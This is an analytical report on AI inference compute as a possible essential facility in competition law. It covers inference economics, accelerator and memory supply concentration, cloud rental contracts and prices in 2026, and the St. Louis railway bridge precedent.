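# Inference Compute as an Essential Facility and the Concentration of AI Power

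## Inference, compute and the idea of an essential facility

In competition law, an essential facility is an input that rivals need in order to compete and cannot practically replace or reproduce. The law may require whoever controls it to give them access. Bridges, local telephone lines and electricity grids are familiar candidates, and the hardware that runs artificial intelligence is a newer one. Every chatbot answer uses time on specialised chips, which few firms make and few own in large numbers. Besanson and Celani (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, argue that commercial advantage in AI is moving from building models to running them, and that the firms running them at the largest scale often compete with their own customers.

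Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has spoken of a future in which intelligence is "a utility like electricity or water". In *AI as a Public Utility*, the law professor Sitaraman (2026) quotes this remark and asks which layers of the AI industry warrant regulation and which tools of utility law would suit each.

### Training, inference and tokens

A large AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which set the strength of the connections between simple processing units. Training is the search for good values for these weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, the first stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators, chips that specialise in the parallel arithmetic of AI. Developers then refine the model for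 particular uses with further examples and rewards for good output. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Inference is the use of a trained model, for example to produce a travel itinerary when someone asks for one. A single request costs very little, but the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, pointed out in a 2023 primer that the total can exceed the cost of training once a model has answered hundreds of millions of requests. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that about half of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2025 went to inference and half to research and training, which had taken the larger share in 2024.

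A developer that loses its training capacity is stuck with its existing model for a while, but one that loses its inference capacity immediately loses the ability to serve its customers.

Providers measure and bill inference in tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, as a rule of thumb, a token is about four characters of English text, and 100 tokens make about 75 words. Summarising a 1,500-word contract in 150 words therefore takes roughly 2,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, add tokens that the customer never sees but that OpenAI bills as output, so even a short reply can be expensive. Much of the recent progress in AI has come from using more computation during inference.

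People in the industry use "compute" both for an amount of calculation and for the machines that perform it, but in arguments about ownership the word means the machines.

### Open and closed models

Once training ends, a model's weights are a file, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers offer only an app. Many sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to a model that stays with the provider. Models available only in these ways are closed. Open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, have weights that outsiders can download and run under a licence.

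A model can be open-weight without being open source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that Meta's Llama licences restrict what users may do and that Meta does not release the training code. But a developer cannot take back weights it has released, because other people keep their copies.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the best open models have trailed the best closed models by only four months since January 2026. For many purposes, then, a business that dislikes a closed provider's terms can find a good substitute among open models, but it still needs somewhere to run it.

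### The path of a request

Suppose a lawyer summarises a contract with a tool sold by a small software company. The tool adds its own instructions to the text and sends everything to a model provider's API. The provider's servers check the account and its usage limits, select a version of the model and queue the request for a group of accelerators in a data centre. High-bandwidth memory, stacked beside each chip, holds the model's weights and supplies them at great speed. The accelerators generate the summary token by token, and the API returns it to the tool.

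Model providers usually do not own those accelerators. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from the cloud companies Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Some of the companies they rent from are also competitors. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes an agreement under which Anthropic pays xAI, which develops the Grok models, up to $15 billion a year to rent all of one data centre and part of another.

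The software company could also buy the same model through a cloud service such as Microsoft's Azure or Amazon's Bedrock, which runs the model on machines that its developer does not control. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* records that Anthropic counts all the revenue from such sales as its own, pays for the computing capacity and also gives the cloud provider a share of the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue and paid nothing for the machines. Alternatively, the company could download an open-weight model and rent accelerators to run it. It would then no longer need the model provider, but it would still need a cloud provider.

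The table covers the firms that make accelerators, following the supply chain upwards from components to products. It uses the lower layers in the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*.

| Layer | What it supplies | Prominent firms |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | High-bandwidth memory for accelerators | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| Chip design | Accelerator designs and the software that drives them | Nvidia, AMD, Google |
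| Fabrication and packaging | Finished chips, joined to their memory | TSMC, Samsung, Intel |
| Data centres | Buildings, power, cooling and networks | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta |
| Clouds | Computing capacity for rent | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Model providers | Trained models, through an API or as a download | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek |
| Applications | The products people use | OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, many smaller firms |

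Google appears in five of the seven rows, an example of what economists call vertical integration, where one firm operates at two or more stages of the same supply chain. This often makes sense. Besanson and Celani accept, for example, that a provider's own products may respond faster because they run close to the machines and share stored data with them.

The worry is foreclosure, which means using control of an input that rivals need to shut them out of a market or weaken them in it. If the cloud provider that rents accelerators to the contract-summary company launches its own summary tool, it gains a reason to treat that company badly. It might weaken the company without refusing service or changing the posted price, by slowing responses at busy hours or delaying access to the newest features.

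### A bridge that rival railways must cross

Lawyers have a much older example of the same problem, in which one railway owns the only bridge across a river that divides a city. A second bridge would cost more than its traffic could repay, so rival railways can reach customers on the far bank only if the owner lets them cross. The bridge is a bottleneck input, and an essential facility if the law may compel the owner to open it to rivals.

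In 1912 the US Supreme Court ruled on a case about railway access to St. Louis. Justice Lurton wrote in the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, that twenty-four railways converged on the city but none passed through it, and that a bridge over the Mississippi cost far too much for each railway to have its own. Two bridges and a ferry company had once offered independent ways across the river. The Terminal Railroad Association, owned by fourteen of the railways, acquired all three. Another railway could become a joint owner only if every existing owner consented.

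Short accounts often omit that both bridges were toll bridges, which any railway could use on equal terms. Control came from the short lines that connected the bridges to the railways' own tracks. Lurton wrote that unless railways accepted the terms of the companies that ran those lines, "none could enter, though the gate stood open". An open-weight model is in a similar position. Anyone may use it, but running it requires accelerators that usually belong to someone else. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, finding that open weights are necessary but not sufficient to create a shared stock of models, since the compute behind them can remain in private hands.

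The editors of Competition Policy International trace the essential facilities doctrine to this case. On the classic account, a monopolist that denies a competitor access to an essential input breaks American or European competition law, though courts have attached different conditions in each. The case may not support the doctrine as well as lawyers have assumed. In a US Federal Trade Commission working paper, Reiffen and Kleit concluded that no foreclosure had occurred and that the case was one of plain horizontal monopoly, in which competing routes came under one owner. The opinion gives them some support, because the Court accepted that outside railways could apparently use the terminals at the same charges as the owners. On that reading, the harm came from the loss of alternative routes, and the question for AI is how many independent sources of compute remain.

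Unlike the rail crossings at St. Louis, accelerators are numerous and movable, and no single one is indispensable. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, a chip commonly used as a unit of comparison, by the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped AI developers probably had the use of less than half of the world's working total. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) proposes a market in the idle capacity of gaming PCs, office workstations and laboratory machines. For inference, the proposal has to get around the problem that checking a stranger's answer takes about as much compute as producing it again.

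But Epoch AI also calculates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. If other providers have no spare capacity, a company refused compute by one of them has little alternative.

### Market power and wider power

The claim that compute is an essential facility depends partly on whether compute owners have market power. The OECD describes dominance, a strong form of market power, as a firm's ability to act largely without regard to what its rivals, buyers or suppliers do. A typical sign is profit that stays well above a fair return on capital for a long time. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that American and European regulators are investigating the risk of monopoly in key parts of the AI industry.

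Market shares are hard to measure, at least for the models that run on the hardware. Thomas (2026), in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, considers revenue, token volume, downloads and web traffic as measures and finds it difficult to get comparable data for the whole market. A download count, for instance, does not show how often anyone ran the model. Where market shares are inadequate, Thomas argues, authorities have to examine competition and its effects directly.

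The other question is whether compute owners hold the wider power to decide who may use advanced AI, and for what. This power comes from the physical nature of the hardware. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* draws on work by Sastry and colleagues, who observed in 2024 that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that very few firms produce it. Someone can copy a model's weights from one laptop to another unnoticed, but cannot move a data centre that way. The data centre's operator can also measure each customer's use and cut any customer off.

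Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, promised to distribute superintelligence widely. His answer to scarcity was that large companies should build more compute and devote most of it to people's individual goals. In *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, the law professor Goodman (2026) objects that the companies would still decide how to allocate it. That control matters even if nobody is overcharged. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes university researchers who are legally free to study the most advanced systems but lack the machines to reproduce or challenge the developers' claims about them.

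Market power is different from the power to decide who can use AI and for what. A dominant memory manufacturer could raise prices for the whole industry without being able to see or stop what anyone's chatbot was doing. But if five clouds competed fiercely on price and all enforced the same list of forbidden uses or obeyed the same government order, a customer they refused could not buy computing at any price, even though a competition authority would find no monopolist. States already use the supply chain to control access. The AI Now Institute's 2023 primer describes the American export controls that barred Nvidia from selling its best accelerators in China, a decision about who could have advanced computing that had nothing to do with Nvidia's prices.

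Some uses of the wider power are legitimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists as a drawback of open-weight models that people can run them outside monitored environments, which makes misuse harder to prevent and trace. An operator can use the same power to cut off criminals as well as competitors, and a duty to serve everyone on equal terms would restrict both uses unless the drafters included an exception.

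## Why running a large model needs accelerators and fast memory

Compute can be a bottleneck input only if nothing cheaper and more common can do the same work. An office computer could in principle run any open-weight model, since inference is a long series of multiplications and additions, but the model may not fit in its memory, and if it does, ordinary memory delivers the weights too slowly.

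### How a model produces a token

In the example of the lawyer's contract, the input is 2,000 tokens and the summary is 200. The model turns each input token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Mistral Large 3, which the French developer Mistral released in December 2025, has 61 layers, according to the website ApX. Each layer contains an attention step, which lets a token use information from the tokens before it, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each token's numbers separately and accounts for most of the weights. After the last layer, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one.

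Engineers call reading the prompt "prefill". The software has all 2,000 tokens from the start, so the chip can load a layer's weights once and apply them to many tokens in parallel. The speed of prefill therefore depends mainly on how fast the chip can do arithmetic. As a rule of thumb, each weight that a token uses requires one multiplication and one addition. For a model that uses 49 billion weights per token, reading the contract takes about 200 trillion operations. A processor that performs one trillion operations a second would need more than three minutes, and an accelerator that performs a thousand trillion would need a fifth of a second.

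During prefill, the attention steps compute a "key" and a "value" for every token. When the model processes a later token, it uses the keys to find relevant earlier tokens and the values to get information from them. The software stores the keys and values in memory, in the key-value cache. Without this cache, the model would have to reprocess the whole contract for each new word of the summary.

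Providers can also reuse a cache between requests that begin with the same text, such as a tool's standing instructions. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* lists the model's price as $0.70 per million input tokens, or $0.07 per million for cached ones.

The chip then writes the summary in the "decode" phase. Each new token depends on the one before, so the chip cannot produce all 200 in parallel. For each token, it reads the necessary weights and the cache from memory, does a little arithmetic, and adds the new token's key and value to the cache.

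### How much memory a trillion parameters take

Model cards, the data sheets that developers publish with their models, count parameters, which are the weights and a small number of other learned values. The memory they need is

weight memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported that the weights were released on 29 October 2026. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* gives the model's size as 1.05 trillion parameters, so the weights take 2.1 TB at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. At 8 bits they take 1.05 TB, about the total memory of 65 laptops with 16 GB each. The Chinese company Moonshot AI has published a larger model. Its *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* gives the size as 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take 5.6 TB at 16 bits.

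Quantisation stores each parameter in fewer bits. Like rounding prices to the nearest ten cents, it saves space but loses some accuracy. *Mistral Large 4*, a guide from Unsloth, which publishes compressed versions of open models, measures how often the compressed model's most likely next token matches the original's.

| Nominal precision | File size | Same favourite token as the original |
|---|---|---|
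| 8-bit | 1,115 GB | not given |
| 4-bit | 605 GB | 97.8% |
| 2-bit | 378 GB | 95.6% |
| 1-bit | 233 GB | 90.6% |

The smallest file uses nearly two bits per parameter rather than one, because this method compresses some parts of the model less than others. In a 200-token summary, 90.6% agreement means that the most likely token differs at about 19 places. Many of these differences will be harmless synonyms, but in a long program one wrong token can break the code. Developers can get better results by preparing a model for low precision during training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking* describes a model built this way for 4 bits, and the company calls the savings in memory and response time "lossless".

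Mistral Large 4 uses only some of its parameters for each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which the feed-forward step of most layers consists of many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. Mistral counts 49 billion of the model's 1.05 trillion parameters as active. In Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the router picks 16 of 896 experts, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, and 104 billion of the 2.8 trillion parameters are active. This design greatly reduces the arithmetic and memory reads for each token, but it does not reduce the memory the model occupies, because the next token may need any of the experts.

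The cache comes on top of the weights. In a standard design its size is

cache size = 2 × layers × attention heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

The 2 stands for the key and the value, and the heads are parallel copies of the attention step, each of which can capture different connections. Some models share keys and values between several heads, which lowers the count. ApX lists 128 heads of 128 numbers each for Mistral Large 3. Over 61 layers, that makes about two million numbers per token, or 4 MB at 16 bits each. A 100,000-token conversation would fill 400 GB.

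Mistral Large 3 avoids this by storing a compressed record of about 512 numbers per layer and computing the keys and values from it. The cache then takes about 62 KB per token, or 6 GB for 100,000 tokens. *Running Mistral Small 4 119B NVFP4 on NVIDIA DGX Spark (GB10)*, a user's post on Nvidia's developer forum, reports that the model ran on a workstation with 128 GB of memory only with this compression switched off. The larger cache then limited conversations to 40,000 tokens, while the same model handles more than 260,000 on suitable accelerators.

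### Why bandwidth limits the speed

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read from its memory. It sets a ceiling on how fast a model can write a single answer:

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

At 8 bits per parameter, generating each token with Mistral Large 4 requires reading 49 GB of parameters from memory. Unsloth counts 52 billion active parameters rather than 49 billion because it includes the parts that convert tokens into numbers and back. Nvidia's B200 accelerator reads its high-bandwidth memory at about 8 TB/s, which limits Mistral Large 4 to 163 tokens a second and Kimi K3 to 77. A desktop computer with ordinary memory running at 100 GB/s could generate two tokens a second with Mistral Large 4, if it had a terabyte of memory.

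During decode, a chip serving one person spends nearly all its time waiting for data from memory. For each token, the B200 takes about six milliseconds to read 49 GB, while the arithmetic, roughly 100 billion operations, would take about a tenth of a millisecond on a chip capable of a thousand trillion operations a second.

Actual speeds usually fall below the ceiling because the chip also has to read the cache and the software is imperfect. Speculative decoding can exceed the ceiling. A small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass, so reading the weights once may yield two or three tokens.

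No single accelerator can hold the whole model. A B200 has about 180 GB of memory, so holding the 8-bit version with room to spare takes a server with eight of them, or 1.44 TB in total. The eight chips can read different parts of the model at the same time, at a combined 64 TB/s, which raises the theoretical maximum speed for one answer to about 1,300 tokens a second. But the chips have to combine their partial results in every layer before any of them can begin the next.

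That is why accelerators in a server have dedicated links that respond in millionths of a second. If the chips sat in different cities and each exchange took 20 milliseconds, a model with 61 layers would need at least 1.2 seconds per token. Engineers can work around slow connections by giving each machine a run of consecutive layers, so that data crosses the network only a few times per token. But the machines then work one after another, so one answer comes no faster than it would from a single machine with enough memory. Schemes to pool idle computers, such as the one in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, face this obstacle with any model too big for one participant's machine.

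### Why scale lowers the cost

A chip that is waiting for data from memory has spare arithmetic capacity, which operators use by batching requests. The accelerator reads a layer's weights once and uses them in computing the next token of many customers' answers.

Suppose that eight B200s read all 1.05 TB of Mistral Large 4 for every round of tokens. At 64 TB/s a round takes about 16 milliseconds, so a single customer would receive 61 tokens a second. With 164 customers in the batch, each would still receive 61 tokens a second, and the server would produce 10,000 in total. Cache reads and delays between chips would lower these figures in practice.

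The gain from batching is especially large for mixture-of-experts models. In Kimi K3, each expert in a layer handles on average one token in 56. With only a few tokens in the batch, the chip fetches an expert from memory and uses it once. With a thousand, it uses each expert for about 18 tokens per fetch.

Rental cost translates into cost per token as follows:

cost per million tokens = chips × hourly price per chip ÷ tokens per hour × 1,000,000

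At an illustrative price of $6 an hour for each chip (actual rents depend on the supplier and the contract), the eight chips cost $48 an hour however many people use them.

| Tokens per second | Tokens per hour | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 360,000 | $133 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 million | $13.33 |
| 10,000 | 36 million | $1.33 |

Mistral charges $2.10 per million output tokens. To match that price on chips rented at $6 an hour each, an operator would have to generate about 6,350 tokens a second around the clock, not counting the work of reading prompts. If customers came only during an eight-hour working day, even the server generating 10,000 tokens a second would cost $4 per million. A law firm that rented the same machines and requested one summary at a time would pay close to the per-token cost in the top row.

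Memory limits how many requests a server can batch. The 8-bit weights leave about 325 GB of the server's memory free. If Mistral Large 4's cache is as compact as its predecessor's, that is enough for about 2,600 contracts of 2,000 tokens each, or about 50 conversations of 100,000 tokens each. Customers with long documents therefore cost more to serve, and more memory makes a chip more valuable even at the same speed.

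Despite these economies of scale, the market can support thousands of servers like the one in the example, whereas the traffic at St. Louis could not support a separate bridge for each railway. The server costs about $420,000 a year and works well with a few hundred simultaneous users, a level of demand that many companies have. Large providers still have an advantage, because they can smooth out busy and quiet hours across many customers and spread a mixture-of-experts model over more chips. But the economics of serving one model do not by themselves create a natural monopoly, a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than two. The case for calling compute a bottleneck therefore has to rest more on access to chips.

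### Substitutes for the newest accelerators

The simplest way to need less hardware is to use a smaller model. Developers often make one by distillation, in which they train a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one. The Decoder reported that Mistral Small 4 has 119 billion parameters, but only about 6 billion are active at a time, in four of its 128 experts. According to *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, it needs two Nvidia H200 or B200 accelerators or two AMD MI300X accelerators, or a single B200 with 4-bit weights and shorter conversations. At 8 bits per weight, it reads about 6 GB per token, so a computer with 100 GB/s of memory bandwidth could produce up to 16 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read.

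How much quality the user gives up depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several measures, including GPQA, a test of PhD-level science, and a ranking based on users' votes. A year-old model may be good enough for summarising contracts, but it probably isn't for a company selling a coding assistant, because its rivals can offer the newest models. Even Mistral Large 4 lags in coding. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* reports that graders in blind comparisons preferred the code of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 78% of prompts.

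A determined user can run the full Mistral Large 4 on desktop hardware. Unsloth recommends its 1-bit version for an Apple Mac Studio with 256 GB of memory or a pair of Nvidia's DGX Spark workstations, neither of which uses high-bandwidth memory. Generating each token with the compressed model requires reading about 11 GB from memory. The Spark's memory delivers about 273 GB/s, which limits it to about 25 tokens a second, and the second machine adds capacity but no speed if the two divide the layers between them. That is fast enough for one person to chat comfortably, but if the model first produces 5,000 tokens of hidden reasoning, the user waits more than three minutes for the answer to begin. The weights also fill most of the memory, leaving little room to serve other users. A workstation can therefore replace a cloud service for an individual professional such as a lawyer, but it is not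 enough for a software company to compete with a cloud provider.

Older data-centre chips come closer to a real alternative. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* states that the 675-billion-parameter model runs at 4 bits on one server of Nvidia's H100s or A100s, and the A100 dates from 2020. The 4-bit version of the newer Mistral Large 4 takes up 605 GB of the 640 GB on eight 80 GB chips, which leaves 35 GB for caches, enough for about five long conversations at a time. With so small a batch, the cost per token rises steeply. Older chips also gain less from compression. vLLM's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* notes that the B200 runs 4-bit models much faster because its circuits calculate directly in that format, whereas on the H100 and A100 4-bit models save memory but run no faster than 8-bit ones. An operator can work around both problems by using more of the old chips,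 if it can find them and pay for the electricity and space.

Some chips do without high-bandwidth memory and hold the weights in memory built into the processor, which is far faster but takes up a lot of silicon. The first chip from the American company Groq had 230 MB of this memory, so holding Mistral Large 4 at 8 bits would take more than 4,500 chips. Cerebras, another American firm, makes a processor the size of a dinner plate with 44 GB, and 24 of those would hold the weights. Both designs can generate a single answer very quickly. Field-programmable gate arrays, which users can reconfigure after purchase, are available off the shelf, but the OECD considers them potentially less cost-effective in the long run than chips designed for the job. It also found that none of the start-ups making specialist AI chips had won a significant share of the market.

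The large technology companies' own accelerators have been more successful, but customers have mostly had to rent them through those companies' clouds. Customers get a different chip, but a large technology company still owns it.

When fast memory is scarce, ordinary memory may be scarce too. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, finds that AI's demand for high-bandwidth memory has caused memory shortages across industries. The same manufacturers make both kinds, and high-bandwidth memory takes up capacity that could have gone into ordinary chips. Howell also says a glut could follow, which would make every memory-heavy alternative cheaper.

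### Falling prices and growing demand

Better models, compression, batching and chips have together cut the price of AI very quickly. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, estimated in September that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The estimate is based on the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model reached 75% on the hardest version of the GPQA science test at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did roughly as well for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold fall (Tabarrok, 2026, *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*). Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the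 price of AI has fallen overall four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing and six times as fast as that of computing.

The rate of decline varies widely with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year depending on the level of performance, and others as low as about threefold for problems from AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition. Prices also reflect sellers' profit margins and discounts, so they are an imperfect guide to how much hardware a task takes. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) points out that Epoch's figure tracks what last year's performance costs this year, not the average price of AI. A customer who always buys the best model sees a much smaller decline, if any.

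Falling costs quickly weaken the bottleneck for a business with fixed needs. If the contract-summary company is content with today's quality and its costs follow Epoch's trend, in two years it will pay about 1/169 as much per summary. It could then run a small model on modest hardware, and a cloud provider's refusal to serve it would be inconvenient but would not threaten its business.

Total demand for accelerators can still rise, because lower prices lead customers to buy more and to set harder tasks. When the price of a given level of performance falls 13-fold, spending grows if people use more than 13 times as much. Usage can grow that much without a matching rise in the number of tasks, because a model may reason at length before it answers, or work for hours as an agent that reads files, runs programs and corrects its own mistakes. Mistral reports that its new model matched the strongest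 open rival on a coding test with 47% fewer tokens per task, but the company still reports tokens per task in millions.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, and finds that its compute spending is rising fourfold a year. Some of that money pays for training, but the number of users is growing too. In October Epoch AI reported that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled, and estimated that the world could soon have nearly two billion AI agents, an upper bound that assumes they run on cheap models. In November it still described demand for AI chips as exceeding supply, and a small company that wants eight accelerators to run an open-weight model competes with Anthropic for them.

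## Who controls the chips, the memory and the data centres

A company that wants eight accelerators rents them from a cloud provider, but firms further up the supply chain largely determine the price and how long the company waits. The OECD finds that each level of this chain often has only a few suppliers, so a disruption at one supplier spreads to everyone further down.

### Memory, chip designs and factories

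SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In late 2025 SK Hynix had more than half of the market by revenue, and the other two had about a fifth each. *Samsung could become HBM market share leader in 2027* (Chen, June 2026) reports that Samsung might overtake SK Hynix with HBM4, the sixth generation of this memory.

Nvidia is the leading chip designer by a wide margin. Its chips provided more than 60% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* puts its data-centre revenue at $75.2 billion in a single quarter of 2026. According to the OECD, designing a competitive chip takes thousands of engineers, years of research and hundreds of millions of dollars. Google has done it with its TPUs and Amazon with its Trainium chips, though customers mostly have to rent these chips. AMD sells to anyone, and Huawei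 serves Chinese customers whom American export rules bar from buying Nvidia's best products.

The largest buyers can mix suppliers. Anthropic, for example, rents Trainium, TPU and Nvidia chips, and Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 it had Trainium chips equivalent to about 500,000 Nvidia H100s at one Amazon campus in Indiana. A small company with software written for Nvidia's chips, and no engineers to rewrite it, has much less choice.

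Competition between chip designers also adds less to supply than one might expect, because Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all rely on TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer that earns about 70% of the world's revenue from making chips to other firms' designs. AMD's accelerators need space in the same factories as Nvidia's, and memory from the same three firms. TSMC also does much of the packaging, using a process called CoWoS that mounts the processor and its memory side by side on one piece of silicon.

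TSMC's capacity can grow faster than analysts expect, though. Creative Strategies' *In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough* raised its estimate of 2025 CoWoS capacity from at most 30,000 wafers a month to more than 80,000.

### Who holds the accelerators

Five companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but rented much of it to others. Epoch AI's estimates for the five best-equipped AI developers therefore mix owned and rented machines:

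| Company | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 | Who used them |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million, owned | Its AI lab probably used slightly under half; cloud customers and other Google products used the rest |
| Meta | about 2.3 million, owned | Its AI lab perhaps used half; much of the rest chose posts and adverts |
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million, mostly rented | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more, mostly rented | Anthropic |
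| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000, mostly its own | xAI |

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had access to 20% to 30% of the world's working AI compute, and the labs inside Google and Meta had roughly another 15%, so the five are estimated to have had less than half. The range is wide because nobody knows how many of the chips sold by then were running. Epoch AI assumes a delay of one quarter between sale and operation, which gives a world total of 16 million H100 equivalents. A delay of two quarters would give 12 million and raise the five developers' share. The figures also leave out machines on which cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which could add as much as five percentage points to that share.

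So about half of the world's accelerators, or more, did other work. Smaller developers and companies running open-weight models used some of them, and others went to robotics, biology, video and social media recommendation systems. A company looking for compute cannot rent most of these chips, since those that rank Instagram posts for Meta, for example, are as unavailable to outsiders as those that train chatbots.

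The leading AI developers' share of the world's compute is probably growing. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled each year to 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% of the stock between them and kept outgrowing it at that rate, they would use about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. It presents this as a simple illustration, not a forecast. The industry might not be able to afford such growth, since spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year.

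Neoclouds such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda own far fewer chips than the hyperscalers, but renting out chips is their main business. They are not always independent of the hyperscalers. *The Great GPU Shortage*, published by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis in April 2026, describes a common arrangement in which a hyperscaler rents a neocloud's whole cluster and passes the capacity on to an AI developer. The neocloud can then borrow cheaply, because its lenders rely on the hyperscaler's credit, and the hyperscaler takes part of the revenue without buying any machines.

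### How buyers reserve capacity years ahead

SemiAnalysis divides the rental market by length of contract. Some customers rent by the hour or for up to three months, often using leftover capacity. Smaller AI companies typically sign for one to three years. The largest developers sign for four or five years and take clusters of 50 or 100 megawatts, or roughly 24,000 to 48,000 of the chips in Nvidia's GB300 system. That system links 72 B300 chips, a successor to the B200, so closely that they can work on one model together.

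Long contracts benefit both the developer and the neocloud. The developer gets enough machines for the growth it expects and can influence the design of the cluster. The neocloud can use the contract to borrow from a bank for the same number of years and buy the chips with little risk that rents will fall before it has repaid the loan. But these contracts leave little capacity for later buyers. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次"环比下跌"，需求崩了吗？* (2026), which draws on SemiAnalysis data, AI developers and hyperscalers tied up almost all new chips in five-year contracts for most of 2026, because they found it easier to raise money, and trade in contracts of under three years almost stopped.

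Sellers also began to ask for more money in advance. SemiAnalysis found smaller AI companies agreeing to contracts of more than four years with prepayments above 20%, which had been unusual for such long terms. At $5 per chip per hour, 1,000 chips cost about $175 million over four years, so a 20% prepayment would be $35 million. *AI Compute Scarcity Emerges as GPU Rental Prices Surge 48%*, a summary by gmays, reports that CoreWeave raised its prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three.

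Memory buyers reserve supply in much the same way. In August, *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026) cited industry sources who said manufacturers had completed much of their negotiation over who would get next year's output. SK Hynix told investors in October that long-term agreements covered more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The company expects the memory shortage to last until 2030, according to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026).

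SK Hynix benefits if customers believe that forecast, since fear of a shortage leads them to sign long contracts at high prices. Investors were less convinced. Even after a jump on the day of the announcement, the company's shares stood at about half their mid-year peak.

A long contract may pay for a factory or data centre that nobody would otherwise have built, so it does not necessarily harm competition. The harm to smaller buyers depends on how much capacity remains open to them in the meantime, and rents are the best available sign of that.

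### Rents in 2026

The price of a one-year H100 rental contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Older chips normally become cheaper to rent as better ones arrive, and in 2025 most observers expected the same of the H100. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s that spring, half of the providers it asked had none. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

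The rental price of the newer B200 rose much faster. Tunguz, using an index from the price-data company Ornn, recorded an increase from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in late April. By 28 November the price was $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

Rent increases this large hurt anyone who runs an open-weight model on rented machines. An operator matching Mistral's price of $2.10 per million output tokens on eight B200s would have to generate about 2,400 tokens a second to cover the early-March rent, and about 10,000 to cover the late-November rent. In the earlier example, reaching 10,000 tokens a second took 164 simultaneous customers under ideal conditions.

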